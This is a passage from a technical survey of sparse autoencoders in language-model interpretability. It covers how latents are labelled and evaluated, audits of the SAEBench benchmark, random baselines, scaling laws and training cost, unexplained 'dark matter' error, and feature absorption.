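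The Qwen team treats latents mainly as development tools. In one example, a model given an English prompt began mixing Chinese into its answer. The team ranked the latents by strength, found a strongly active one for Chinese, and suppressed it. The answer then stayed in English. The team then added an extra training loss on language-specific latents to make such switches rarer.

It also compared benchmarks by the sets of latents their questions activate. Two benchmarks with similar sets probably test similar abilities. If a small sample of a benchmark's questions activates most of its set, many of the other questions are probably redundant.

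Reconstruction scores for such collections can be misleading because a few activations, especially at the first token of a text, can be enormous. Suppose one activation in 128 is a hundred times as long as the rest, and an SAE reconstructs it perfectly but explains only 70% of the variance among the others. The SAE still explains 99.6% of the overall variance, because the giant activations account for nearly all of it. The Qwen team left such outliers out of its training data. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) re-measured 44 released SAEs, including ones from Google and OpenAI, and reports the unexplained variance in ordinary content separately from the total.

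### How a latent gets its label

Nobody can label millions of latents by hand, so researchers use the two-step method that Cui and colleagues applied to their weighted SAEs. One language model describes a latent from the passages that activate it most, and another uses the description to predict which new passages activate it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a typical version, in which GPT-4o-mini wrote each description from up to 15 passages and then judged whether each of 100 new passages activated the latent. Half of them did, and the score is the share of correct judgements, so guessing gives 50%.

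Using a similar method on Gemma, McDougall and colleagues found that rarely active latents are slightly easier to describe than common ones. Their training penalised common latents enough to eliminate any active on more than 10% of tokens. Wider dictionaries and more active latents improved the reconstructions but had little effect on the labelling scores.

An inaccurate label can still score highly. Suppose a latent responds only to the Golden Gate Bridge and its label is "bridges". Random passages rarely mention a bridge, so the label predicts almost perfectly which of the 100 passages activate the latent. If the 50 inactive passages were all about other bridges, the score would fall to 50%. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore rate a label as well supported only if it passes tests with closely related passages that don't activate the latent, and distinguishes the latent from similar ones.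 They rate the evidence as moderate if the label succeeds on ordinary unseen passages, and weak if it rests only on chosen examples.

Labels based on a latent's strongest activations can also misdescribe its weak ones. The Arabic latent looks almost perfectly specific when it activates strongly, but three quarters of the tokens that barely activate it are not Arabic. Bricken and colleagues argue that strong activations matter more because they change the model's predictions more. That argument is solid for a one-layer model, where a latent's effect on the output is close to proportional to its activation, but less certain for deeper models.

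### Four different claims

Even a perfect label would establish only one of the things that people want from SAEs. Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four claims:

- Recovery: the SAE has found the features that are really there. A direct test requires knowing the features in advance, which in practice means using synthetic data.
- Interpretability: a description of the latent correctly predicts when it is active or what effect it has, and rules out similar descriptions.
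- Faithfulness: the explanation identifies a computation that the model actually uses.
- Usefulness: the latents help with a particular task, compared with other ways of doing it.

Any of these can hold without the others. A latent for positive sentiment might predict the tone of a review, and adding its direction might make the model write more cheerfully, even if the model does not use that latent to judge reviews. Recovery and faithfulness can also conflict. Bricken and colleagues avoided more powerful dictionary-learning methods partly because these might extract features that the model itself cannot read from its activations. An SAE's encoder is about as simple as one of the model's own layers, so the model can plausibly detect whatever the encoder can. On this view, closing the amortisation gap would not necessarily give better explanations.

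### Tests with known features

Korznikov and colleagues tested recovery on synthetic activations with 100 dimensions. They generated 3,200 random feature directions and added together about 20 of them, with varying strengths, to make each activation. They then trained four types of SAE with exactly 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so that the settings matched the truth. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two directions of length 1.)

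In one version, where all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200, while TopK found 99.9%. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because it uses a fixed number of latents per activation, which makes training less likely to find an alternative solution.

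In the other version, the most common features occurred about 20,000 times as often as the rarest, which is closer to real text. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

The second result looks less bad if we count occurrences instead of features. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. An SAE that finds only common features therefore covers much of a typical activation, but it would miss rare features, which may include the ones that matter for safety. Counting occurrences also doesn't improve the result in the version where all features were equally common.

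The synthetic data is demanding because its features are crowded, with 20 active in 100 dimensions, while the team's SAEs on a real model had 160 active latents in 2,304 dimensions. But its features occur independently, unlike real ones, which makes the task easier. On SynthSAEBench, a synthetic test that includes correlated features, TopK again did best. With L0 at 20, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others.

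Different training settings may give better results. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs of five types on the same benchmark with its recommended settings. Nearly all of them scored between 0.56 and 0.79 on a similar measure, which matches latents and features one to one. These scores are not strictly comparable with the 7–9% figure, but SAEs do not always fail as badly as that figure suggests. None of Chanin's SAEs came close to full recovery, however.

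### Partly random autoencoders

Researchers do not know the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues tested how well an SAE does when part of it cannot learn. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and compared them with three restricted versions. The first had fixed random decoder directions. The second could adjust its decoder directions, but had to keep each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third had a fixed random encoder and learned only its thresholds and decoder.

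The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing trains a classifier to recognise a concept, such as a profession or a language, from the one or five latents most associated with it. The editing test starts with a statement such as "Paris is in France" and swaps in latent values from another city, such as Tokyo. It scores whether the country changes to Japan while other facts about Paris, such as its language, stay the same.

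| Measure | Fully trained | Directions kept near random | Random directions | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The version with directions kept near random also scored 0.88 for its labels, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, and that passing the standard tests therefore does not show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

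The claim that the baselines match the fully trained SAE is too strong. That comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline does well on all of them. Across the models, layers and types of SAE tested, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for editing.

Two of the three baselines also have an encoder that learns freely. The encoder determines when a latent is active, and the labelling and probing scores depend only on that. These baselines' good scores show that an SAE can get well-labelled latents without well-chosen decoder directions, which is a problem for anyone who uses those directions to steer. They do not show that learning is unnecessary, since the encoders still learn. The random encoder is a better test of that, and only about 30% of its latents had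 labels that scored above 0.7.

Training can still shape directions that are kept near their random starting points. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point consists of 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times a perpendicular one, which training can choose freely. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, so a latent can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a feature while obeying the limit. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that exact alignment with a given feature is practically impossible, but this does not rule out partial alignment.

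They also tried a limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3 with a feature. The score for probing with one latent fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and the score for editing from 0.73 to 0.68. This supports their view that these tests hardly depend on the decoder directions.

Another weakness of the editing test is that an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5, because the score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. One baseline on Llama-3-8B collapsed during training. It explained none of the variance and its probes did no better than guessing, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 and every baseline scored between 0.49 and 0.51. In these cases the baselines score close to the trained SAEs because neither can edit facts well.

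Korznikov and colleagues say their work criticizes evaluation methods and is not a verdict on SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new type of SAE train the same three baselines and report the gap between the SAE and the baselines on each measure.

### Untrained language models

In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs normally, but on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. Automated labelling gave similar scores to latents from random and trained transformers. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that this holds for average scores in several of the settings tested. In those settings, the scores do not distinguish what a model has learned from structure that was there before training.

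An untrained transformer can produce understandable latents because it still gives every token its own vector, which the residual stream carries forward. An SAE can find a direction for the token "bridge" that a labelling model can describe accurately. Understandable latents can therefore reflect patterns in the text that the model hasn't learned. This also weakens one argument from the one-layer model. Its two copies were trained on the same dataset, so their similar latents may partly reflect the data rather than something both copies learned to compute.

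Other findings are harder to explain this way. In an untrained model, the English and Japanese words for "bridge" have unrelated vectors, so there would be no reason for one latent to respond to both, or to a photograph of a bridge. Removing an Arabic latent from an untrained model also wouldn't specifically harm its predictions of Arabic characters, because it cannot predict them anyway. A comparison between trained and untrained models would therefore be more informative if it covered what kinds of concepts the latents represent, as well as how well a model can describe them.

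### SAEBench and its audit

SAEBench, a collection of tests that Adam Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025, is the usual way to compare SAEs. It measures reconstruction and sparsity, and also includes tests that are supposed to measure the quality of the latents. Chanin, one of its developers, examined six of these tests in 2026.

| Test | What it measures | What Chanin found |
|---|---|---|
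| Sparse probing | Accuracy of classifiers that use a few latents, on 5 datasets | Follows true quality on synthetic data, but noisy with one latent |
| sae-probes | The same, on 113 datasets | The most reliable test, but weak at separating similar SAEs |
| Automated labelling | How well descriptions predict when latents are active | Low noise, but weak at separating similar SAEs |
| RAVEL | Whether an edit changes one fact and leaves others alone | Low noise in the overall score |
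| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | How far deleting latents removes a bias from a classifier | Can rank better SAEs below worse ones |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting latents harms the classifier for one category and spares the others | Almost unrelated to true quality at its standard setting |

Chanin first ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. For TPP with 50 latents, two scores had to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable, although the average score was 0.094. For sae-probes with one latent, a difference of 0.004 was enough.

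Next, he ran the tests repeatedly during SAE training. When he deleted 500 latents, the SCR and TPP scores got worse as training went on, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

He also used synthetic data, where he could compare each score with the true quality of the SAE. Sparse probing agreed fairly well with true quality, with rank correlations of about 0.5 to 0.9 in most cases. (A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the SAEs in the same order and −1 if the order is reversed.) But it saturated with 16 latents, where probes on nearly every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, even though the SAEs differed greatly in how well they recovered the features. SCR had a correlation of −0.64 with 500 latents deleted. Even at its standard setting of 10, it ranked a perfect dictionary with perfect codes below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Labelling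 and RAVEL need real text and a real language model, so he could not check them this way.

SAE developers usually compare versions that differ only slightly. To imitate this, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each from three random seeds. Only seven of 34 measures showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than chance: four measures of reconstruction, sae-probes with one and with five latents, and the overall RAVEL score. On several of the others, including standard sparse probing with one latent, a different variant scored best with each seed. Some published improvements in SAE design may therefore be noise.

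The audit is also relevant to the comparison with partly random SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues used standard sparse probing. Chanin found that, on this test, the scores of two single runs with one latent must differ by 0.035 to be told apart. Korznikov's trained SAE and the one with random directions differed by 0.03. Averaging three runs, as they did, reduces the noise, but the test could still easily miss a real advantage. Repeating the comparison with sae-probes would be more informative.

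Reconstruction error separated SAEs more clearly than any other measure in the audit, but the synthetic results show that an SAE can have low reconstruction error and still recover features poorly. McDougall and colleagues note that the field has no agreed measure of SAE quality.

### Evidence from changing individual latents

These controls show that good average scores don't prove an SAE has recovered the model's features. We learn much less from them about a particular latent that someone has studied in detail. The Arabic latent predicts Arabic text, which a program can identify, and removing the latent has the expected effect on the model. For many other latents, the only evidence is a label and perhaps a few examples of steering.

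Successfully steering a model along a direction is weaker evidence than it seems that the model normally uses that direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample from Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, and a simple case illustrates it. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, but it has no effect on later layers. The second can change the model's verdict on a review, but it is always zero on normal text, so the model must normally reach its verdict in another way. A researcher picks the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) and replaces a positive review's component along it with that of a negative review. The activation changes from (1, 0) to (0, −1), and the verdict turns negative. The direction tracks sentiment and editing along it changes the verdict, but the model doesn't use it to judge normal text.

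Clamping a latent at ten times its normal maximum carries the same risk, because it pushes the activation far outside its usual range. The Golden Gate demonstration shows that the direction can make Claude talk about the bridge, but not that Claude uses the direction when answering an ordinary question about San Francisco. Setting the latent to naturally occurring values and comparing the effect with that of other edits of the same size would give better evidence.

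Removing a latent can also make it look unused when the model normally uses it. If the model has a second route to the same answer, its output may not change. To establish faithfulness, researchers need to know what the latent affects in later layers as well as whether the final answer changes.

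## What dictionaries miss, and what it costs to enlarge them

A dictionary larger than Anthropic's biggest one for Claude 3 Sonnet would explain more of the variance and cover more concepts. But as dictionaries grow, the compute required rises steeply, and part of the error hardly shrinks.

### Loss as equivalent training compute

Replacing a model's activation with an SAE's reconstruction raises the model's loss. The size of this rise is hard to judge on its own, because language models improve very slowly as training compute grows. The same rise can be equivalent to losing most of a strong model's training compute but a much smaller share of a weak model's.

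The percentage of loss recovered is linear in loss, which hides both how much damage an SAE does and how that damage depends on the strength of the model. Suppose a model trained with C times the compute of the one under study has a loss of 1.5 + 1.5C^(−0.05). The original model (C = 1) then has a loss of 3.0. In the earlier example, an SAE raised this to 3.2, which counted as 98% of the loss recovered, but a model trained with only 8% of the compute would also have a loss of 3.2. For a weaker model with a loss of 4.5, the same rise of 0.2 would be equivalent to keeping 28% of its compute.

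Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) made this conversion for GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They trained an SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens, using activations from five sixths of the way through the model. With the SAE's reconstruction inserted, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% for loss recovered.

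The 10% figure does not mean that the SAE found 10% of GPT-4's features. Common patterns account for most of a model's predictive success, so an SAE could miss many rare features without raising the loss much. The figure also covers only one layer. Studying how latents in several layers interact requires inserting several reconstructions, each with its own error.

The conversion requires a loss curve for comparable models of different sizes, which is often hard to obtain, and recent results are mostly reported in other units. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) reports a best explained variance of 0.72 in its main experiments, for an SAE on Llama-3.1 8B with about 131,000 latents, 32 of them active per token. Explained variance can't be translated into compute. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, allowing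 160 active latents instead of 80 generally improved the predictions of Qwen3-1.7B but barely changed the explained variance.

An SAE can explain more of the variance than another and still raise the model's loss more. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a small research log from 2026, compares SAEs with eight active latents in the middle layers of two Pythia models. The SAE for the 70-million-parameter model explained 81% of the variance, and inserting its reconstruction raised the loss by 66%. The SAE for the 410-million-parameter model explained 96% but raised the loss by 77%. The larger model's activations have about 18 times as much variance, so errors look smaller relative to it. The difference in loss between the two models was within the noise, and these SAEs were trained on only 10 million tokens. With 32 active latents and ten times as much training, the rise for the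 larger model fell from 29% to 8%.

### How common a concept must be

Templeton and colleagues tested which concepts a dictionary leaves out. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet prompts that each named a concept and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude then described each latent, and a person judged whether any description was specifically about the concept. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them.

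The team repeated the search for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each group, and counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the SAE's training data. Frequency predicted which concepts had a latent. The threshold at which a dictionary became more likely than not to include a concept was similar in all four groups, slightly below one divided by the dictionary's number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, with about 12 million live latents, this is roughly one mention in 12 million tokens.

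By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents, roughly 80 times as many as the largest Sonnet dictionary has. If 65% of the latents died again, the dictionary would need nearly three billion in total. The training data must grow too. Such a concept would appear about 40 times in the 40 billion tokens that Gao and colleagues used. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each feature to learn it, the data required grows in proportion to the number of features.

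A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues give the example of two latents, one for large cities that are not capitals and one for places in New York State, which together identify New York City. Someone searching the dictionary for a New York City latent would not find one. The SAE's training data was similar to Sonnet's, so it is also unclear which dataset's concept frequencies matter.

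### How the error falls with size

Researchers describe the effect of size with scaling laws, formulas fitted to many training runs. Gao and colleagues first asked how low the error can get for a given amount of compute. Their fit for GPT-4 is

unexplained variance = 0.09 + 0.056C^(−0.084),

where C is now the SAE's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Halving the second term takes about 3,800 times as much compute. Setting C to 1 extrapolates the formula by several orders of magnitude, but it suggests that spending as much on one SAE as on GPT-4 itself would still leave about 15% of the variance unexplained.

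They also trained SAEs until performance stopped improving, and fitted a formula that predicts unexplained variance from the number of latents, n, and the number active per token. With 32 active latents, the formula reduces to 0.20 + 1.49n^(−0.163), and with 128 it reduces to 0.18 + 2.14n^(−0.221). The table shows the predictions. The last two rows extrapolate far beyond the SAEs they trained.

| Latents | 32 active | 128 active |
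|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 42% | 34% |
| 1 million | 36% | 28% |
| 16 million | 30% | 23% |
| 1 billion | 25% | 20% |
| Unlimited | 20% | 18% |

The constant in each formula is a floor on the error that adding latents cannot lower. Gao and colleagues had not been sure there should be one, but including it made the fits much better. They suggest that activations may contain something other than sparse features, such as unstructured noise. Their two fits give floors of 9% and 18–20%, so its size is uncertain. Koriagin and colleagues fitted 96 runs on Llama-3.1 with 32 active latents and estimate a maximum explained variance of 0.76, or a floor of 24%.

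Training compute grows faster than the dictionary. For autoencoders trained on GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to finish training rose roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. Ten times as many latents therefore needed about 4.5 times as many tokens. Each token also took ten times as much compute to process, so the total compute rose about 45 times. Gao and colleagues expect the number of tokens needed to grow faster eventually, because otherwise the number of tokens per latent would approach zero. Larger language models also needed more latents to reach the same error.

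An SAE can have low error and still explain nothing. With unlimited latents and only one active at a time, it could reconstruct every possible activation by giving each one its own latent. In the range that Gao and colleagues tested, however, larger dictionaries usually had other advantages besides lower error. On GPT-2 small, their individual latents detected the concepts in 61 classification datasets more accurately, and removing a latent affected fewer of the model's possible next tokens.

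### Dark matter

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error left in an SAE's reconstructions, which they call dark matter. They trained a linear map to predict an SAE's error vector from the original activation. The part the map predicts is the linear error, and the rest is the nonlinear error.

The distinction is useful because features that an SAE has not learned should leave linear error. Suppose an activation has four features on perpendicular axes, and the SAE has latents for the first three. Its error is the activation's component along the fourth axis, which a linear map can compute exactly. Now suppose the SAE also has a latent for the fourth feature, but one that activates only above a strength of 0.5. A strength of 0.4 leaves an error of 0.4, while a strength of 2 leaves none. No linear map fits both cases. Adding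 latents for new features would remove the first kind of error but not the second.

The linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors, depending on the SAE. The size of the error was even more predictable, and large SAEs mostly did badly on the same tokens as small ones. For SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with about 60 active latents, Engels and colleagues fitted the total unexplained variance as 0.186 + 2.708W^(−0.317), where W is the number of latents. The nonlinear error stayed at about 0.122 regardless of width.

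For a dictionary of a million latents, the formula gives an error of 21.9%. About 3.3 points of that would disappear with unlimited width, 6.4 points are linear error that would remain, and 12.2 points are nonlinear. By these figures, more than half of the error is nonlinear, and enlarging the dictionary does not reduce it.

Several tests suggest that the two kinds of error differ. Engels and colleagues trained one new SAE on the linear error and another on the nonlinear error. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance in that error unexplained, compared with 54% for the other SAE, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower for interpretability. Both differences are modest, but the nonlinear error did raise the model's loss, roughly in proportion to the size of the error.

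Replacing the encoder with a step-by-step search over the same dictionary reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. SAE outputs from the preceding attention layer, MLP layer and residual stream each predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error, so some of it is structure that other dictionaries capture. As the dictionaries grew, the nonlinear error stayed constant in middle layers but shrank a little at several other layers.

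### When common features absorb the new latents

Extra latents may also go to features that the dictionary already covers. Some features seem to occupy a curve or surface, such as a circle, instead of a single direction. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) analyzes how such features could affect a growing dictionary.

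An SAE can cover a circle with a few latents, or fit it slightly better with dozens that each handle a short arc. If the circle is present on 10% of tokens and one more latent would lower its error by 0.0001 each time, the average gain is 0.00001 per token. A latent for a new feature that occurs once in a million tokens might remove an error of 1 each time, but its average gain is only 0.000001, so training uses the latent for the circle.

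Two rates determine whether this becomes serious. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and the error on a curved feature covered by n latents is proportional to n^(−β). If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents. If β is smaller, and all features are curved, the number found grows only as the number of latents to the power (1+β)/(1+α). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, 100 times as many latents would find about 25 times as many features. A single curved feature can also cause a large shortfall. In one simulation where the most common feature was curved and all others were simple directions, 100 million latents found 3 million features.

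Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave like this, and their experiments give some reasons to doubt it. They did measure a β of about 0.05 on hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions. But when the feature also varied in strength, as real features seem to, the SAEs stopped benefiting from more latents after about two per dimension. In Gemma's SAEs, few latents had a near-duplicate, whereas one would expect many if latents were crowding onto curves.

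Their estimate of α also looks too high. In two Gemma SAEs, latent frequency fell with rank as a power law with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74, which they read as an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But their own formula gives the exponent as −(1+α), so these measurements would make α negative and put the SAEs in the harmless regime. Latent frequencies are only a rough guide to feature frequencies, though, so the measurements don't establish which regime the SAEs are in.

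### The cost of finding everything

Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they had found orders of magnitude fewer features than Sonnet's middle layer contains. They argued that finding all the features in every layer would take much more compute than training Sonnet had, and concluded that the field "must find significantly more efficient algorithms".

They gave no calculation, but a rough one is possible for Llama-3.1 8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. An SAE with a billion latents, trained on one of the model's 32 layers, would have about 8 trillion weights, a thousand times as many as the model. In the largest runs by Koriagin and colleagues, explained variance levelled off at about 1,200 different activations per latent, at every dictionary size. If that held for a billion latents, the SAE would need about 1.2 trillion tokens, about a twelfth of the roughly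 15 trillion Meta used to train the model. At a thousand times the compute per token, a single pass over them would take about 80 times the compute of the model's whole training. Software that skips inactive latents could cut this only to about 14 times, because the encoder still has to compute an input for every latent.

The calculation extrapolates nearly four orders of magnitude beyond the data, and nobody knows how many features a model has or whether "all the features" is a sensible target. A dictionary that combines common latents to represent rare concepts could be much smaller. Templeton and colleagues also point out that a dictionary needs to be trained only once, and that finding the latents for a new task then usually takes only one or a few well-chosen prompts. But even ordinary collections take substantial resources to train. The Qwen3 project describes full suites as "highly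 resource-intensive", and for its 8-billion-parameter model it covered only the residual stream of the first nine layers.

### Attempts to make training cheaper

One saving comes from reusing activations. Koriagin and colleagues stored a limited set and trained on it repeatedly, keeping the total number of training tokens fixed. If U activations are each repeated R times after the first pass, their formula counts them as

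U[1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))]

fresh ones. Repeats are worth nearly as much as new data while R is well below the constant R*, and almost nothing far above it. R* falls roughly with the square root of the dictionary size, so large dictionaries gain less from repetition. With 1.28 billion training tokens, 20 million stored activations were enough for about 16,000 latents and 160 million for about 131,000, which reduced storage by factors of 64 and 8.

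This requires less storage and fewer runs of the language model, but the SAE takes as many training steps as before. The SAE may also miss rare features. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens has a 15% chance of appearing among 160 million activations, and its absence would not visibly change explained variance.

Other methods share work between neighbouring layers, whose residual streams are similar. Researchers can start training one layer's SAE from its neighbour's weights, or train one SAE for a whole group of layers. With groups of four, a 32-layer model needs 8 SAEs instead of 32. These methods can reduce the work by at most a factor equal to the number of layers, and a shared dictionary may blur features that exist in only one layer. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that comparisons have not yet established what such methods preserve from layer to layer.

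Expert routing, which Templeton and colleagues suggested, could save more compute. A small router sends each activation to one of many groups of latents, and only that group's encoder runs. With 64 equal groups, encoding takes about a sixty-fourth as much compute. In the Llama example, the most favourable estimate for all 32 layers was about 450 times the model's training compute. Grouping layers in fours and using 64 experts would together reduce that to a little under twice the training compute. This assumes that neither method loses anything, which is unlikely. A concept that appears in many kinds of text would need a latent in every group that receives such text, so some of the added capacity would go to duplicates.

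Factorised encoders reduce the computation per latent. In a Kronecker factorisation, the encoder computes two short lists of numbers and gets each latent by combining one entry from each list. Two lists of 64 entries take 128 dot products and produce 4,096 latents. This assumes that features are organised as such combinations. "Red car" and "blue house" might fit, since each combines a colour and an object, but an arbitrary collection of concepts would not.

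Each latent in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* uses only seven coordinates and shares its weights between encoding and decoding. In a 4,096-dimensional stream, it therefore has seven weights instead of 8,192. But a random direction in that space typically has a cosine similarity of at most about 0.14 with any direction that uses only seven coordinates. Unless the model's features line up with the coordinates, these latents can help reconstruct the features, but no single latent can match one.

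A dictionary can include rare concepts without becoming very large if it covers only a narrow domain. Suppose a concept occurs once in a billion tokens overall, but only in texts on one branch of physics, which make up one token in 10,000. Within those texts it occurs once in 100,000 tokens, so by the frequency rule a dictionary with about 100,000 live latents should include it. This works only if the threshold depends on the concept's frequency in the SAE's training data, not the language model's. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) develops specialised SAEs of this kind. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, selecting the data and using a tilted loss both improve access to rare concepts. A tilted loss gives more weight to activations that the SAE reconstructs badly. With a tilt of 1, an activation with a loss of 3 gets about seven times the weight of one with a loss of 1.

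A specialised dictionary is practical to train and well suited to a known concern, such as whether a model represents a particular biological hazard. But the researcher has to choose the domain in advance. According to Templeton and colleagues, a main advantage of dictionary learning is that it can reveal concepts nobody had thought to look for, and a narrow dictionary can do that only within its own subject.

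## Whether the learned features are stable units

Even a dictionary with a latent for every concept might be only one of many workable descriptions of a model's activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into simpler ones. Whether latents are canonical matters most when someone wants to use them to rule something out. For example, an inactive deception latent doesn't show that the model isn't representing deception if other latents can carry the same information.

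### Splitting and absorption

As dictionaries grow, broad latents often split into narrower ones. In the one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger dictionary had three latents instead, one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Splitting need not be a problem if the pieces are easy to find. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE with separate latents for tokens that start with "l" and with "L". Either one latent or two could be more useful, depending on the task.

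Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions s and t of length 1, each present at strength 1. The activation for the word "short" is then s + t. An SAE with one latent for each feature represents it as (1, 1), with an L1 penalty of 2. If the second latent's direction is instead (s + t)/√2, which also has length 1, that latent alone can reconstruct the activation at strength √2, with an L1 penalty of about 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, so training favours the merged latent because its penalty is lower.

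The general latent must then output 0 on "short". It can do this with input weights of s − t, which give a dot product of 1 for other words that start with S and 0 for "short". Training can also reach this solution gradually, since the L1 penalty already falls to 1.62 when the second latent takes over only half of the "starts with S" part. TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, but merging frees one of the k places for another latent, and Chanin and colleagues found absorption in those SAEs too.

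The merge loses no information here because "short" always starts with S. In a toy model with four features, Chanin and colleagues found that an SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only with a second, more general one, the general feature's latent stopped activating whenever the specific feature was present. When the specific feature occurred with the general one 95% of the time, absorption was partial, and the general latent activated at about two thirds of its usual strength.

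### Missing words in a spelling task

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma-2-2B to give the first letters of words, where the right answer is always known. For each letter they trained a linear probe, a classifier that learns one direction from labelled activations, and found the latent that matched it best. None of Google DeepMind's public SAEs for the model had latents that identified first letters as well as the probes did. The latents of sparser SAEs tended to be right when active but to miss many words, while those of less sparse SAEs tended to catch more of the words but also to activate on words starting with other letters.

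In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines how often a detector is right with how many cases it finds, was 0.81. But it did not activate on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, activated instead. Latent 1085's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of that direction.

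The model used this information. Removing latent 1085 lowered the logit (raw output score) for the letter S by more than 6 relative to the other letters, while every other latent had an effect of less than 0.5. After the researchers took the probe's direction out of latent 1085, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

The low similarity of 0.12 also helps explain why training favors absorption so strongly. At that similarity, the rest of the latent is about eight times as strong as its "starts with S" part. Merging then avoids about 94% of the sparsity penalty for coding the letter separately, compared with 59% in the example above.

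Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low, since it includes only cases where the main latent did not activate at all and a single other latent dominated. It also covers only the first 18 layers, because removing a latent has little effect once attention has moved the information about the letter to another token. *SAEBench* (2025) compares latents with the probe's direction instead of removing them, so its version of the test works at any layer.

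The calculation does not depend on anything specific to letters, so a latent for deception could also fail to activate on a familiar type of deception that has its own latent. The passages that activate the general deception latent most strongly would not reveal this failure.

### Combined latents

Sparsity can also favour merging independent features, which is called feature composition. Leask and colleagues give the example of three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time. If there are instead nine latents, one for each combination, only one needs to be active. Ten colours and ten shapes would need 100 latents for this instead of 20, so a larger dictionary has more room for composition.

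Leask and colleagues tested what larger dictionaries add by inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. A latent is novel if inserting it improves the reconstruction. If the reconstruction gets worse, the latent duplicates something the smaller SAE already covers and has to replace the corresponding latents instead. Testing every combination would take too long, so they classified latents by their cosine similarity to the nearest latent in the smaller dictionary, using a threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2.

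In a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in a smaller SAE with 768. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE reconstructed activations noticeably worse where that phrase occurred. Smaller dictionaries are therefore incomplete. Some of the larger SAE's other latents each resembled several latents in the smaller one, which suggests that they are combinations of those latents.

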